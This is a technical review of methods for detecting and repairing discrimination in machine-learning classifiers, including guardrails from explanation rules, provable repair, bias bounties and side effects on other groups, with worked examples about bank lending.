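FairFLRep needs labelled records that were not used to train the network. It divides them into those the network classifies correctly and those it misclassifies. It then looks for weights linked to unequal treatment of the groups, based on how strongly each weight affects the output and how much the network's error would change if the weight changed slightly. In a second stage, it adjusts the selected weights to reduce the inequality while trying to preserve the correct predictions.

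Openja and colleagues tested the method on four image datasets and four tabular ones, including Adult Census and COMPAS. They report that it ran faster than existing repair methods, such as Arachne, and consistently improved fairness more while preserving accuracy. The results were worse when they left fairness out of either the search for weights or the repair.

The FairFLRep experiments measured fairness between groups, for instance by comparing the groups' rates of favourable predictions or false positives. This makes sense for photographs, which have no "sex" field to change. But equal rates between groups do not rule out discriminatory cases, so the results do not show whether FairFLRep reduces the number of such cases. Researchers could find out by running Themis or PyFair on the Adult Census networks before and after the repair.

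### Descriptions that generate training data for text

*DISCERN* (Menon and Srivastava, 2024) directly tests whether a description of a cluster of text-classifier failures improves retraining. It compares training examples generated from the description with examples generated from the cluster's members alone. Menon and Srivastava aim to improve accuracy, and they use "systematic biases" to mean groups of texts on which a classifier makes unusually many mistakes, whether or not the texts concern a protected group.

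DISCERN first groups validation texts by meaning and picks the groups where the classifier's error rate is above its overall rate. One language model then describes what the texts in a group have in common. For news stories about a court ruling on an internet law and the regulation of internet phone calls, it might write "stories about government regulation of the internet". A second language model checks which texts fit the description, and the first revises it, up to five times. The description passes if it fits more than 80% of the texts in the group and less than 20% of the others.

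A description can meet this standard and still have low precision. If a group contains 50 of 1,500 validation texts, a description that barely passes could match 40 texts in the group and almost 290 outside it, for a precision of about 12%. A bank could not use such a description as a guardrail, but it may still be good enough for generating training data, where texts that fall outside the group do less harm.

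Finally, a language model writes new examples that fit the description, and Menon and Srivastava retrain the classifier with them. With 1,000 new examples, the accuracy of a small language model changed as follows:

| Task | Before | Examples from cluster members | Examples from first description | Examples from revised description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of question | 58.5% | 78.0% | 79.0% | 79.2% |
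| News topic | 75.8% | 80.7% | 81.0% | 83.4% |
| Sentiment of tweets about COVID | 47.7% | 48.1% | 48.6% | 49.1% |

On the first task, most of the improvement came from simply adding data, and the description contributed about one percentage point. The description helped most clearly on news topics, where the revised version added 2.8 points and the first draft added only 0.3. Elsewhere the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. More data did not always help. On the COVID tweets, accuracy was 51.6% with 500 examples from revised descriptions and 49.1% with 1,000.

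Imprecise descriptions could be worse than none. In the groups where the classifier had performed badly on the question and COVID tasks, retraining on examples generated from the first descriptions left higher error rates than retraining on examples generated without a description. Examples from the revised descriptions led to lower error rates than either. If the same holds for discrimination, a bank that generates training cases from Remi's rules should use the few rules with high precision rather than the full list of several hundred.

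Menon and Srivastava also found that people identified new examples of a problem about 25% more effectively with descriptions than with a list of cluster members. DISCERN could in principle work with discriminatory cases if it grouped texts by whether changing an identity word changes the prediction, but Menon and Srivastava did not test this.

### Retraining hate-speech classifiers

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, study discrimination by classifiers that decide whether an online comment is hate speech. They make counterfactual pairs by replacing words that identify a group, such as "black" or "Muslim", with words for another group. They measure individual unfairness as the average change this causes in the probability of the predicted class.

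One of the methods they tested, counterfactual data augmentation, adds copies of the training comments with the identity words swapped. Since each copy keeps the original label, both members of the pair teach the classifier the same answer, which the 5% recipe does not ensure. The results for BERT, a widely used language model, were mixed:

| Type of bias | Individual unfairness | Gap in false positives | Gap in false negatives |
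|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 3.17 → 0.50 | 0.50 → 5.88 | 10.04 → 18.45 |
| Gender | 0.66 → 0.50 | 0.03 → 2.00 | 11.98 → 7.57 |
| Religion | 1.27 → 0.90 | 5.77 → 5.67 | 30.90 → 24.12 |

All values are in percentage points. For race and gender, a gap is the difference between the two groups' error rates. For religion, which has three groups, it is the sum of each group's distance from the average.

For race, changing the identity words made much less difference after retraining, but the gap in false positives (harmless comments wrongly flagged as hate speech) grew from 0.50 to 5.88 points. Accuracy fell from 78.4% to 76.8%. Both fairness results can be true because comments that mention black people and comments that mention white people differ in more than the identity word, so a classifier can ignore the word and still make more mistakes on one set of comments. No method that Wang and colleagues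 tested improved every measure for every type of bias.

Large language models can also classify comments, and users can change the prompt instead of retraining the model. Instructing Qwen3 to be fair lowered its individual unfairness from 2.55 to 2.02 for race, from 2.41 to 1.83 for gender and from 3.32 to 1.71 for religion. Including a few worked examples in the prompt raised all three figures.

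### Using explanations of single predictions

Wang and colleagues also tested 14 variants of methods that score how much each word contributed to a prediction. Occlusion, for instance, removes a word and measures how much the prediction changes. The researchers treated the identity word's score as a warning sign and used it for three purposes.

Scores for identity words worked well for spotting biased predictions. With the best methods, comments with a high score for the identity word also tended to have high individual unfairness, even when the classifier had been trained to rely less on such words. The scores also did better than asking a language model to judge whether a prediction was biased. However, a developer who already knows which words to inspect could measure the unfairness instead of estimating it, by swapping the words and comparing the two predictions.

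The scores did not reliably identify the fairest classifier. Wang and colleagues ranked several versions of each classifier by their average score for identity words on validation comments, then compared this ranking with the fairness measured on test comments. Scores can indicate which of one classifier's predictions are most biased but still not be comparable between classifiers, because training can change the scale of the scores as well as the bias.

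Wang and colleagues also report that explanations can reduce bias when used as supervision during training. This is closer to the penalty described earlier than to adding relabelled cases, because the explanations influence what the classifier learns from the existing comments. A word score identifies the protected attribute but, unlike one of Remi's rules, does not describe the kinds of comment where that attribute matters most. The HyFair and Remi experiments do not test the equivalent for tabular data, which would be a penalty on score differences inside the regions that the rules describe.

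## What can be proved about a guardrail or a repair

The experiments on guardrails and retraining count only the discriminatory cases that a search finds. A proof can also cover untested inputs that meet its assumptions.

### When blocking treats both members of a pair alike

Let x and x′ be a counterfactual pair, and let g be a guardrail that equals 1 when it withholds a decision. If every feature that g uses has the same value in x and x′, then g(x) = g(x′). If both are 1, neither person gets an automatic decision. If both are 0, both get the classifier's usual decisions. Such a guardrail therefore can't introduce unequal treatment within the pair, and if it blocks the pair, it prevents any unequal automatic decisions.

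HyFair's rules meet this condition because Akash and colleagues define them on non-protected features, all of which the members of a HyFair pair share. Rules that use an entry such as "husband" are a possible exception, because HyFair adjusts such entries in some records.

Remi's guardrail also uses only non-protected features, but Akash and colleagues let some of these change along with the protected attribute. The argument then fails, because the guardrail can treat a pair unequally that the original program treated alike. In the hiring program PG1, for example, switching ethnicity adds five to the college rank. Its largest rule covers ranks from 14.6 to 17.25 and about 12.0 to 14.8 years of experience. An applicant with 14.8 years of experience from a college ranked 14.7 has a score of 0.1. The counterpart's college is ranked 19.7, which gives a score of −4.9. PG1 hires both because both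 scores are above −5. The guardrail withholds the decision for the applicant, whom the rule covers. The rule doesn't cover the counterpart, who is hired unless another of the 95 rules applies.

The rule's extra conditions on the counterpart don't prevent this, because the second person still fails the condition on their own college rank. The guardrail can also leave a pair treated unequally. For example, an applicant with 13 years of experience and a rank of 16 waits for a reviewer, while the counterpart, ranked 21, gets an automatic rejection. An evaluation that counts a case as solved once the guardrail withholds the first decision would miss this.

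A bank can restore the guarantee by withholding a decision whenever either member of the pair satisfies a rule:

g*(x) = max(g(x), g(x′)).

This works if switching the protected attribute twice restores the original record. It will usually block more people and, like Remi's horizontal rules, requires every applicant's counterpart.

A rule that blocks both members of a pair equally can still block one group more than another. If more women than men have low savings, a rule about savings will withhold more decisions about women.

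### How many decisions a guardrail has to block

Suppose a share p of a bank's applicants are discriminatory cases, and the rules have coverage c and precision q among those applicants. The guardrail then blocks discriminatory cases amounting to a share pc of all applicants. These make up a share q of everyone it blocks, so the block rate is

b = pc / q.

The guardrail misses a share p(1 − c) of all applicants, and a share 1 − b still get a decision. The discriminatory share among decided cases is therefore

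p(1 − c) / (1 − b).

With p = 0.20, c = 0.70 and q = 0.70, the block rate is 0.14/0.70 = 0.20, and the share of discriminatory cases among the remaining decisions is 0.06/0.80 = 0.075. Out of 1,000 applicants, the bank withholds 200 decisions, of which 140 are discriminatory cases and 60 are false blocks. It decides the other 800, including 60 discriminatory cases.

Precision can't exceed 1, so b is always at least pc. A bank that wants to catch 70% of the cases in this example must withhold at least 14% of its decisions, however good its rules are.

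The formulas also show that blocking lowers the discriminatory share among decided cases only if b is smaller than c, or equivalently, if q is larger than p. If q equals p, the guardrail does no better than withholding decisions at random. On the hand-written program PG5, the guardrail did little better than chance, and the share fell only from 48% to 39%.

Precision depends on p, so precision figures from collections filled by search tools can be very misleading. In the example, the rules capture 70% of the discriminatory cases and 7.5% of the others (60 out of 800). If these two rates stay the same but only 2% of real applicants are discriminatory cases, the guardrail blocks 1.4% of applicants correctly and 7.35% wrongly. Its precision drops from 70% to 16%, so about five out of six blocked applicants are blocked wrongly.

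### What a solver can certify

Neither argument shows that the rules catch every discriminatory case. That would require a proof that the classifier treats both members alike in every pair the rules don't cover.

HyFair's solver works on a mixed-integer program, a set of linear conditions in which some variables must be whole numbers. Like Fairify, Akash and colleagues compare two copies of the network, which they write into one program. If a hidden neuron's weighted sum is a, the program includes

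a = u − s, with u ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0,

and a variable z that is either 0 or 1. If z is 1, u must be 0, and if z is 0, s must be 0. This makes u equal to the neuron's output, max(a, 0). For instance, a = −3 gives u = 0 and s = 3, while a = 2 gives u = 2 and s = 0. The solver then maximises |F₁ − F₂|, the difference between the copies' outputs, over all counterfactual pairs. The network counts as fair if the maximum is at most 0.05.

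The printed version defines F₁ and F₂ as each copy's largest output, so for a network with one output per class, it would miss a complete reversal of the decision. Outputs of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) lead to opposite decisions, but the largest output is 0.9 in both. The problem doesn't arise if the network has a single output.

A solver of this kind keeps track of the largest difference it has found and an upper limit on the largest difference possible. Three results are possible:

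- It finds a difference above 0.05. This proves discrimination, and anyone can check it by running the network on the two inputs.
- It brings the upper limit down to 0.05 or less. This proves that the network is fair by this standard.
- It runs out of time. If the largest difference found is 0.01 and the upper limit is 0.60, a pair with a difference of 0.50 may still exist.

HyFair's solver has a limit of 100 seconds. Each copy of the network needs one yes-or-no variable per hidden neuron, so the two copies of BM4, a marketing network with 318 neurons, need around 600. The solver can run out of time on a program this large.

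Either tool can find no cases in a network that has some. Fairify's results cast doubt on HyFair's certificates for BM4 and BM7, but Fairify found no cases in five other networks where HyFair found some. On BM4, Fairify averaged 0.6 cases per run, so some of its runs must have found none. Akash and colleagues acknowledge that their certification depends on the time limit and the starting point, and that it "may not guarantee fairness in general". A completed proof would not depend on the starting point.

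A solver could also check a guarded network. The bank would add the condition that the input satisfies none of the rules, then have the solver find the largest remaining difference. Because the rules are boxes, this condition needs only a few more yes-or-no variables per rule. If the solver finished and found no difference above 0.05, the rules would cover every violation above that threshold. Neither the HyFair paper nor the Remi paper reports such a check.

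Alternatively, the bank could make automatic decisions only in boxes that Fairify has proved free of discriminatory cases. The guarantee would be complete, but the bank would have to withhold every decision in the boxes that Fairify had not reached. On the income networks, these were more than 95% of the boxes after half an hour.

### Repairing a network with a proof

*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) presents ProF, which changes a network's weights and proves that the repaired network is fair for a chosen set of people. The experiments use 100 records drawn at random from the training data as this repair set. For each record x, S(x) is the set of inputs with the same non-protected features and any permitted values of the protected features.

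ProF uses interval bound propagation, which passes ranges through a network instead of single numbers. In an example from the paper, a protected feature x₁ lies between 0 and 8, and another feature x₂ lies between −1 and 1. Two hidden neurons compute

h₁ = max(x₁ + 6x₂, 0) and h₂ = max(x₁ − 6x₂, 0),

and the output is 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂. The network predicts the positive class if the output is at least 0. Each hidden neuron lies between 0 and 14, so the output must lie between −1.8 and 1. This range is safe but too wide. For h₁ to reach 14, x₂ must be 1, and for h₂ to reach 14, x₂ must be −1. The lowest output that can really occur is −0.6.

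The repair has two steps. ProF first uses gradient descent to adjust every layer except the last, to narrow the ranges of the final hidden values for each S(x). It also trains on up to 500 ordinary records to preserve accuracy. This step gives the last layer more similar inputs for people in the same S(x), but it provides no formal guarantee.

ProF then uses a solver to find the smallest change to the last layer's weights such that, for every record in the repair set, either the lowest possible output over S(x) is at least 0 or the highest is below 0. To avoid changing the weights more than necessary, ProF replaces the simple ranges with linear bounds that track how the hidden values depend on the inputs. In the example, the true maximum of h₁ + h₂ is 16, while the simple ranges give an upper limit of 28 and the linear bounds give 19.6. The worst-case conditions still multiply unknown weights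 by unknown hidden values, which a linear solver can't handle directly, so Ma and colleagues use linear programming duality to replace them with equivalent linear conditions.

Their theorems state that, for every x in the repair set, any solution gives everyone in S(x) the same class. They don't cover anyone outside those sets or show that the shared class is correct or favourable. The solver picks whichever class needs the smaller change in weights, so the repair may end discrimination against a woman by refusing her male counterpart too. A solution always exists, because the solver could set all the last layer's weights to zero and give everybody the same answer. Minimising the change makes this outcome unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

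Ma and colleagues tested ProF on Adult Census, Bank Marketing, COMPAS and German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 credit applicants. They compared it with CARE and GRFT, two earlier repair methods, and with fine-tuning on copies that have a flipped protected attribute and the original label. These are averages over nine combinations of dataset and protected attribute:

| Method | Unfair in repair set | Unfair in full dataset | Unfair among random inputs | Accuracy lost (points) | Time |
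|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 9.22% | 10.56% | 4.79% | – | – |
| Flipped copies | 3.56% | 4.13% | 1.90% | 1.81 | about 1 second |
| CARE | 3.33% | 4.54% | 3.49% | 2.37 | 244 seconds |
| GRFT | 2.78% | 3.02% | 1.31% | 3.32 | about 1 second |
| ProF | 0% | 0.43% | 0.33% | 2.27 | 18 seconds |

Only the 0% for the repair set is proved. The other results for ProF are measured. They are very good, and they show that the repair usually, but not always, helps people outside the repair set. After repair for race, 1.48% of the Adult Census records, or about 720 people, were still discriminatory cases, compared with 0.64% for GRFT. On the same task, one search tool still found 74% as many cases as in the original network. On average across all the tasks, the four search tools found between 5% and 16% as many cases as before.

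The German Credit results may not show a successful repair. The repaired networks have no discriminatory cases on any measure, and their accuracy is 69.67%. But a network that approved everyone would also have no discriminatory cases, and its accuracy would be about the same because 700 of the 1,000 applicants are good risks. The accuracy figures alone can't distinguish such a network from a successful repair. The result for sex on COMPAS is more convincing, because the repaired network also has no measured discriminatory cases but keeps an accuracy of 72%, far above what a network that always gave the same answer would achieve.

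Repairing for two protected attributes at once is harder. It reduced the average share of unfair records in the full datasets from 26.26% to 1.85%, but lowered accuracy by 2.90 points.

ProF's running time depends mainly on the size of the repair set. The solver uses one yes-or-no variable per repaired record, regardless of the size of the network, and solving time can grow exponentially with the number of variables. One hundred records took seconds, but a proof for all 48,842 Adult Census records would need nearly 500 times as many variables. The added conditions would also constrain the last layer much more, making it harder to keep accurate.

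A bank could use explanation predicates to choose the 100 records, drawing them from the failure clusters the predicates describe, so that the proof covers people who are more likely to be at risk. Extending the proof to a whole cluster is more difficult. ProF can allow small differences in a non-protected feature, such as one working hour per week, but it then requires one class for the entire neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood were a rule such as "income above $33,500 and savings of at most $8,500", ProF would require the same decision for everybody in it, although fairness only requires the same decision within each pair.

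### Bias bounties

*An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) adapts bug bounties, in which software companies pay outsiders who find bugs, to finding groups on which a classifier makes unnecessary mistakes. A participant submits a pair (g, h), where g is a rule that picks out a group and h is a model that makes fewer errors on that group than the classifier does. The better model shows that improvement is possible and that the group isn't simply hard to predict.

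Let μ be the group's share of the population and Δ the amount by which h lowers the group's error rate. If the submission is accepted, the new classifier is

f_new(x) = h(x) if g(x) = 1

f_new(x) = f(x) if g(x) = 0.

No decision outside the group changes, unlike with retraining. The overall error rate falls by exactly μΔ. Suppose applicants with low savings make up 10% of the population, and the bank's classifier is wrong about 30% of them while a submitted model is wrong about 18%. Then μΔ is 0.10 × 0.12 = 0.012, so an overall error rate of 15% falls to 13.8%.

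If every accepted submission lowers the overall error by at least ε, there can be at most

(initial error) / ε

of them, because an error rate can't fall below zero. With an initial error of 15% and ε = 0.01, the process stops after at most 15 updates. The same argument limits the bank's costs, since it can set a budget in advance if it pays in proportion to μΔ.

The theorem guarantees that the process ends either near the *Bayes optimal* model, which has the lowest error that the available features allow, or at a model that participants can't improve by enough, perhaps because they haven't thought of the right group. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025), an overview of such programmes, overstates this result when it says that the framework guarantees convergence to the Bayes optimal model.

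The bank can't measure μΔ exactly, so it estimates it on a holdout set, records that it keeps aside for checking. It accepts a submission if the estimate is at least 3ε/4. With enough records, all accepted submissions are very likely to have a true value of at least ε/2, which raises the limit on updates to 2/ε. For U submissions and a failure probability δ, the required number of records is

n ≥ 65 · ln(2U/δ) / ε³.

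The number of records needed depends heavily on ε but hardly at all on the number of submissions, which appears inside a logarithm. With 1,000 submissions and δ = 0.05, the bank needs about 689,000 records for ε = 0.1 and about 689 million for ε = 0.01. If it used all 48,842 Adult Census records as the holdout set, the theorem would apply only for ε of about 0.24 or more. That is larger than a typical income classifier's error rate, so the guarantee would be useless. Smaller holdout sets may work well in practice, but this proof doesn't cover them.

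### Protecting groups that were fixed earlier

Groups can overlap, so a later update can undo an earlier one. Suppose the bank has lowered the error rate for applicants with low savings from 30% to 18%. Another participant then submits a model for self-employed applicants that is better on average but worse for those with low savings. The error rate for all applicants with low savings rises to 29%.

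Globus-Harris and colleagues add a check after each accepted update:

1. For every group g that an earlier update introduced, compare the new classifier with each earlier version of the classifier on that group.
2. If an earlier version was better by enough to count as a valid submission, use that version for the group again.
3. Repeat the comparison until no earlier version qualifies.

In the example, the bank would restore the earlier version for everyone with low savings and keep the new model for other self-employed applicants. The process can't loop forever, because every restoration also lowers the overall error. There are still at most 2/ε updates and restorations in total.

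With high probability, the final error on an earlier group is at most its lowest previous error plus ε/μ, where μ is the group's share of the population. This protects large groups much better than small ones. With ε = 0.01, the error for a group that makes up half the population can rise by at most 2 percentage points. For the low-savings group, at 10% of the population, the limit is 10 points, so its error rate could return from 18% to 28% without breaking the guarantee. A group that makes up 1% of the population has no protection, since ε/μ is then 100 points.

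The proofs also assume that the holdout records come from the same population as the people the classifier will judge. Globus-Harris and colleagues point out that their method can't detect a problem caused by unrepresentative records or missing features. The method also treats the labels as correct, so if past loan officers discriminated, a model that matches their decisions more closely counts as an improvement.

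### From errors to unequal pairs

An explanation predicate can serve as the group g in a bias bounty. However, the bounty's guarantee concerns errors within groups, and lowering those errors can increase discrimination. Suppose a failure cluster contains 20% of a bank's applicants, half of them men and half women, and the records show that 80% of the men and 40% of the women repay. Approving everyone in the cluster gives an error rate of 40%, while approving the men and refusing the women lowers it to 30%. μΔ is then 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so the bounty would accept the change at ε = 0.01, even though it would make every applicant in the cluster a discriminatory case.

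We can adapt the proof by counting unequal pairs instead of errors. Let d(x) be 1 if x is a discriminatory case, and 0 otherwise. If g uses only features that the pair shares, an update replaces the decisions for both members or for neither. The overall share of discriminatory cases then falls by μΔ, where Δ is now the reduction in the average of d within the group. If 20% of applicants are discriminatory cases and each update lowers that share by at least one percentage point, there can be at most 20 updates.

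This version also has a flaw, because a model that refuses everybody has no unequal pairs. The bank would therefore have to require that errors within the group do not rise. That condition would weaken the protection for earlier groups, because the bank could no longer restore an earlier version of the classifier that treated a group's pairs more equally but made more mistakes.

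## Measurements of harm moved to other groups and other inputs

A bank can reduce the number of discriminatory cases in its classifier and still leave some people worse off than before. Bias bounties check whether an update harms a group that an earlier one had helped, but HyFair and Remi have no such check. Harm can move in four ways, and most of the evidence comes from methods other than guardrails built from explanation predicates:

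| Where the harm goes | Example at a bank | Measured for HyFair's or Remi's guardrails? |
|---|---|---|
| Other inputs | Retraining ends discrimination among people with low savings but starts it among the self-employed | Partly. HyFair's search counted cases and their severity on guarded and retrained networks |
| Other protected attributes | Closing the gap between men and women widens the gap between races | No. The evidence comes from methods that retrain or adjust classifiers |
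| People who lose a favourable decision | An applicant whom the classifier would have approved gets a refusal or has to wait | No. The evidence comes from the same kinds of method |
| Groups with more blocked decisions | A rule about savings withholds more decisions about women | No. The evidence comes from classifiers that withhold uncertain predictions |

### Other inputs

HyFair's experiments are the only ones that measured how severe the remaining cases were after retraining. These six networks show the range of results, each before and after retraining without rules:

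| Network | Cases found | Average k | Maximum k | Cases at the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC2 | 2,245 → 1,244 | 14.0 → 4.8 | 19.0 → 20.0 | 4 → 3 |
| AC8 | 2,072 → 3,089 | 12.3 → 18.3 | 16.9 → 20.0 | 9 → 1,255 |
| AC12 | 1,662 → 1,483 | 15.7 → 9.2 | 20.0 → 15.0 | 61 → 2 |
| BM1 | 5,358 → 336 | 5.2 → 6.1 | 9.0 → 9.0 | 28 → 26 |
| BM3 | 2,988 → 1,297 | 6.5 → 7.8 | 9.0 → 9.0 | 423 → 386 |
| BM5 | 1,608 → 264 | 3.7 → 4.7 | 6.0 → 9.0 | 25 → 2 |

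On BM5, retraining left far fewer cases, but the worst of them were more severe. On AC8, the retrained network had more cases, and about 40% of them reached the highest possible k. Akash and colleagues attribute such results to new weaknesses that they believe retraining creates.

The increase on BM5 is probably not real. The maximum depends on the single worst input that a search finds, and only two cases per run reached 9 on the retrained network. In a separate experiment that started from solver results, Akash and colleagues had already found a maximum k of 9 in every run on the original BM5. Unless the two experiments counted k differently, cases this severe existed before retraining, and the later search missed them. The same may be true of BM6, where the maximum rose from 8 to 9. Fairify's runs on the original BM6 had an average maximum of 8.2, so at least one of them must have reached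 9.

Retraining clearly made the AC8 network worse. Its average k rose by six, and the number of extremely severe cases rose from almost none to more than a thousand. Search noise cannot explain these increases.

BM1 and BM3 provide better evidence than BM5 that retraining can leave the worst cases in place. On BM1, retraining removed 94% of the cases found but hardly any of those with a k of 9. The searches of the retrained BM1 and BM3 tested about 40% fewer inputs, so the most severe cases may even have become more common among the inputs tested.

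The standard retraining procedure could produce this pattern because it draws its 5% sample at random. On AC2, a sample of 112 would usually include none of the few cases with the maximum k, so the network would learn almost entirely from milder cases. Engineers could test this explanation by sampling severe cases more often, but the HyFair paper reports no such experiment.

On most networks, however, retraining either lowered both the number of cases and their average severity or raised both. Of the 12 networks where the count fell, average k also fell on eight, while the other four had fewer but more severe cases. On the six networks where the count rose, average k rose every time.

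A guardrail carries less of this risk because it leaves the classifier's formula unchanged. In the Remi paper, Akash and colleagues argue that blocking only selected regions avoids creating violations elsewhere. This holds as long as both members of every pair share all the features in the rules, despite the higher count on the guarded AC1.

To detect a shift to other inputs, the bank should test the same inputs before and after the change. Each HyFair search used newly selected inputs, so the totals can't show whether an individual input became discriminatory. Suppose 900 of 10,000 applicants are discriminatory cases before retraining and 300 afterwards. If 280 of the 300 were among the original 900, retraining created 20 new cases. If only 100 were, it created 200. The bank should also count the cases above a fixed k, such as 10, instead of those at the maximum. On BM5, adding the guardrail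 raised the number of cases at the maximum from 25 to 150, but only because the maximum had dropped from 6 to 5.

### Other protected attributes

Developers often repair a classifier for one protected attribute at a time. *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* (Chen, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) tested how this affects fairness for other attributes. The researchers used five datasets, including Adult Census and COMPAS, each with two protected attributes. They applied 11 methods for improving fairness to four types of classifier, targeting one attribute, then measured the gap between groups defined by the other. Using three measures of fairness, they tested each method in 120 scenarios and averaged the results for each scenario over 20 runs.

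The gap for the other attribute grew in 57.5% of scenarios on average. This figure sounds worse than it is, because random variation alone would make a gap grow about half the time. A better indication is that the gap grew significantly and by a large amount in 29.1% of scenarios. The methods differed greatly:

| Method | What it does | Other gap grew | Grew by a large amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair-SMOTE | adds artificial training records to balance groups and labels | 88.3% | 63.3% |
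| Reject option classification | changes decisions near the boundary in favour of the disadvantaged group | 85.0% | 68.3% |
| Reweighting | gives some training records more weight | 49.2% | 2.5% |
| MAAT | combines a model trained for performance with models trained for fairness | 29.2% | 4.2% |
| Equalized odds processing | adjusts decisions to equalise error rates | 22.5% | 3.3% |

Fair-SMOTE is the closest of these to retraining on discriminatory cases, because both add artificial records to the training data. Chen and colleagues explain that balancing the data for one attribute can make it less balanced for another. Retraining on cases found by changing only sex could have a similar effect on race, but neither the HyFair nor the Remi experiments tested this.

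Reject option classification can close the gap between one pair of groups while widening the gap between another. Suppose a bank has 100 applicants in each of four groups and approves 50 white men, 40 non-white men, 40 white women and 30 non-white women. The gap between the sexes and the gap between the races are both 10 percentage points. The bank uses the method to close the gap between the sexes, and the applicants nearest the decision boundary are mostly non-white men and white women, who each belong to one advantaged and one disadvantaged group. If the method changes ten approvals of non-white men to refusals and ten refusals of white women to approvals, men and women both have an approval rate of 40%. But the rate is then 50% for white applicants and 30% for non-white applicants, so the gap between the races has doubled to 20 points.

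Chen and colleagues also found that the gap for the other attribute grew less often when the two attributes were more positively correlated (ρ = −0.64). This makes sense in the extreme case, because two identical attributes would need only one repair. But the correlations in their data range only from −0.07 to 0.10. The two healthcare datasets have almost the same correlation, yet that gap grew in 64% to 74% of scenarios on one and in about 50% on the other, so the correlation is not a reliable way for a bank to predict side effects.

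Later results are more encouraging. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) reports that several methods had side effects of no more than 5% on the other attribute. These include FairMask, MirrorFair and the paper's own method, which tunes correlations in the data. Fair-SMOTE again did much worse.

### Combinations of attributes

Separate checks for sex and race can miss discrimination against a combination, such as black women. The usual measure is the difference between the best-treated and worst-treated combinations. If four combinations have approval rates of 50%, 40%, 30% and 20%, the gap is 30 percentage points. *Failing on Bias Mitigation* (2026), a case study on government data, reports that testing race alone suggested very little bias against African populations, but testing race and religion together revealed discrimination.

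Several methods can reduce such gaps if they consider all the attributes at once. When Chen and colleagues repaired classifiers for both attributes together, MAAT narrowed the gap between combinations in 98.3% of scenarios, FairMask in 93.3%, reweighting in 90.0% and reject option classification in only 6.7%. Across all 11 methods, accuracy fell by an average of 2.4% with two attributes and 2.1% with one. F1 fell by 1.7% with two and 0.8% with one, so accuracy alone doesn't show the full loss in performance. *MIFair* (2026) adds an adjustable penalty to training. On Adult Census, increasing the penalty moved the gaps between groups that share no protected value, such as white men and black women, towards zero.

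HyFair doesn't fully address this problem, because k doesn't show whether black women, for example, usually get the lowest scores. Akash and colleagues acknowledge that HyFair does not handle intersectional fairness, meaning fairness across combinations of groups, and suggest running it once per combination. They count 90 combinations on AC2, which would take 15 days for one network at four hours per search.

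A guardrail can introduce unequal treatment based on an attribute that its designers did not treat as protected. The rule printed for AC2 applies only to people from six countries, including Canada. If a Canadian and a Mexican were otherwise identical and met all the other conditions, the guardrail would withhold the decision about the Canadian and let the one about the Mexican through. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

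Some relevant features may not be legally protected. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives the example of salaries that depend on both gender and caring for children. Correcting for gender alone could disadvantage men who care for children or women who do not.

To check whether a repair has moved harm to other groups, the bank should test the classifier before and after the repair by changing every protected attribute, alone and in combination, including those the repair did not target. It should also compare approval rates across the combinations and report how many people are in each. Adult Census has enough records to average several hundred people in each of 90 combinations, but the rarest would have far fewer, making their results unreliable.

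### People who lose a favourable decision

A gap between groups can narrow because one group gains or because the other loses. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, applied eight methods to 32 prediction tasks, making 256 comparisons. The privileged group received significantly fewer favourable decisions in 52% of them and significantly more in 7%. The unprivileged group received significantly more in 64% and fewer in 3%.

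On average, reweighting lowered the privileged group's rate of favourable decisions from 48.9% to 44.6% and raised the other group's from 34.8% to 38.5%. Some of the people who lost favourable decisions had probably received them because of the classifier's bias. But among people in the privileged group whom the data label as qualified, the share who got a favourable decision also fell, from 70.4% to 64.6%.

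Two protected attributes divide people into four groups, and changes in favourable decisions are hardest to predict for the groups in the middle. The most privileged group lost favourable decisions in 49% of comparisons, and the least privileged gained them in 68%. The second most privileged group gained them in 23 of 84 comparisons and lost them in 25.

Chen and colleagues also applied MirrorFair, one of the eight methods, only to the unprivileged group and kept the original decisions for everyone else. The unprivileged group did as well as under the full method on nearly every task, and the privileged group no longer lost out. The overall rate of favourable decisions rose by 3.3 percentage points instead of 2.3. However, gaps between the groups were often larger than under the full method. This approach also uses one procedure for women and another for men, so two applicants who differ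 only in sex could get different decisions. Chen and colleagues measured fairness only between groups, so their results do not show how many discriminatory cases the approach creates.

### Rules that describe who lost

Nizhnichenkov, Nair and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining knock-on effects of bias mitigation*, tried to describe the people whom mitigation harms. They applied seven mitigation methods to the Adult Census and Bank Marketing datasets and to an artificial set of 4,000 job applicants. They then trained a second classifier, a decision tree, to sort people into harmed, helped and unaffected. HyFair and Remi use the same technique to extract rules, but here the label is the effect of mitigation.

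The study concludes that every mitigation method harms some people, from 5.7% to 21.1% depending on the method and dataset. Its figures don't support this because they include the classifier's ordinary mistakes. The study counts somebody as harmed if the prediction after mitigation is unfavourable but the true label in the data is favourable, without comparing this prediction with the one before mitigation. On Adult Census, the original classifier is 84.3% accurate, so 15.7% of people would count as "harmed" or "helped" even without mitigation.

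Calibrated equalized odds, another method that adjusts decisions, lowered accuracy on Adult Census from 84.3% to 79.5%, so it must have changed the predictions for at least 4.8% of people. But the drop in accuracy doesn't show how many of them lost a favourable prediction.

The second classifier wasn't very successful either. For calibrated equalized odds on Adult Census, the tree classified 80.2% of people correctly, but labeling everybody unaffected would have been correct for 79.4%. One of the tree's rules for harmed people covers unmarried people under 44 who work more than 43.5 hours a week, have modest capital gains and come from Poland or France.

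Nizhnichenkov and colleagues report that reject option classification harms the fewest people. In the study of multiple attributes, it was among the worst methods for the attribute it did not target. The two studies measured different harms, so a good result on one measure does not make the other unnecessary.

A guardrail also takes favourable decisions away from some people. In the earlier example with ten applicants, the bank's rule blocks applicants 1 to 4. The classifier would have refused applicants 1 and 3 and approved 2 and 4, so applicants 2 and 4 lose an automatic approval. Their loss may be temporary if somebody reviews their applications. The reported results of HyFair's and Remi's experiments don't include how many of the withheld decisions were favourable.

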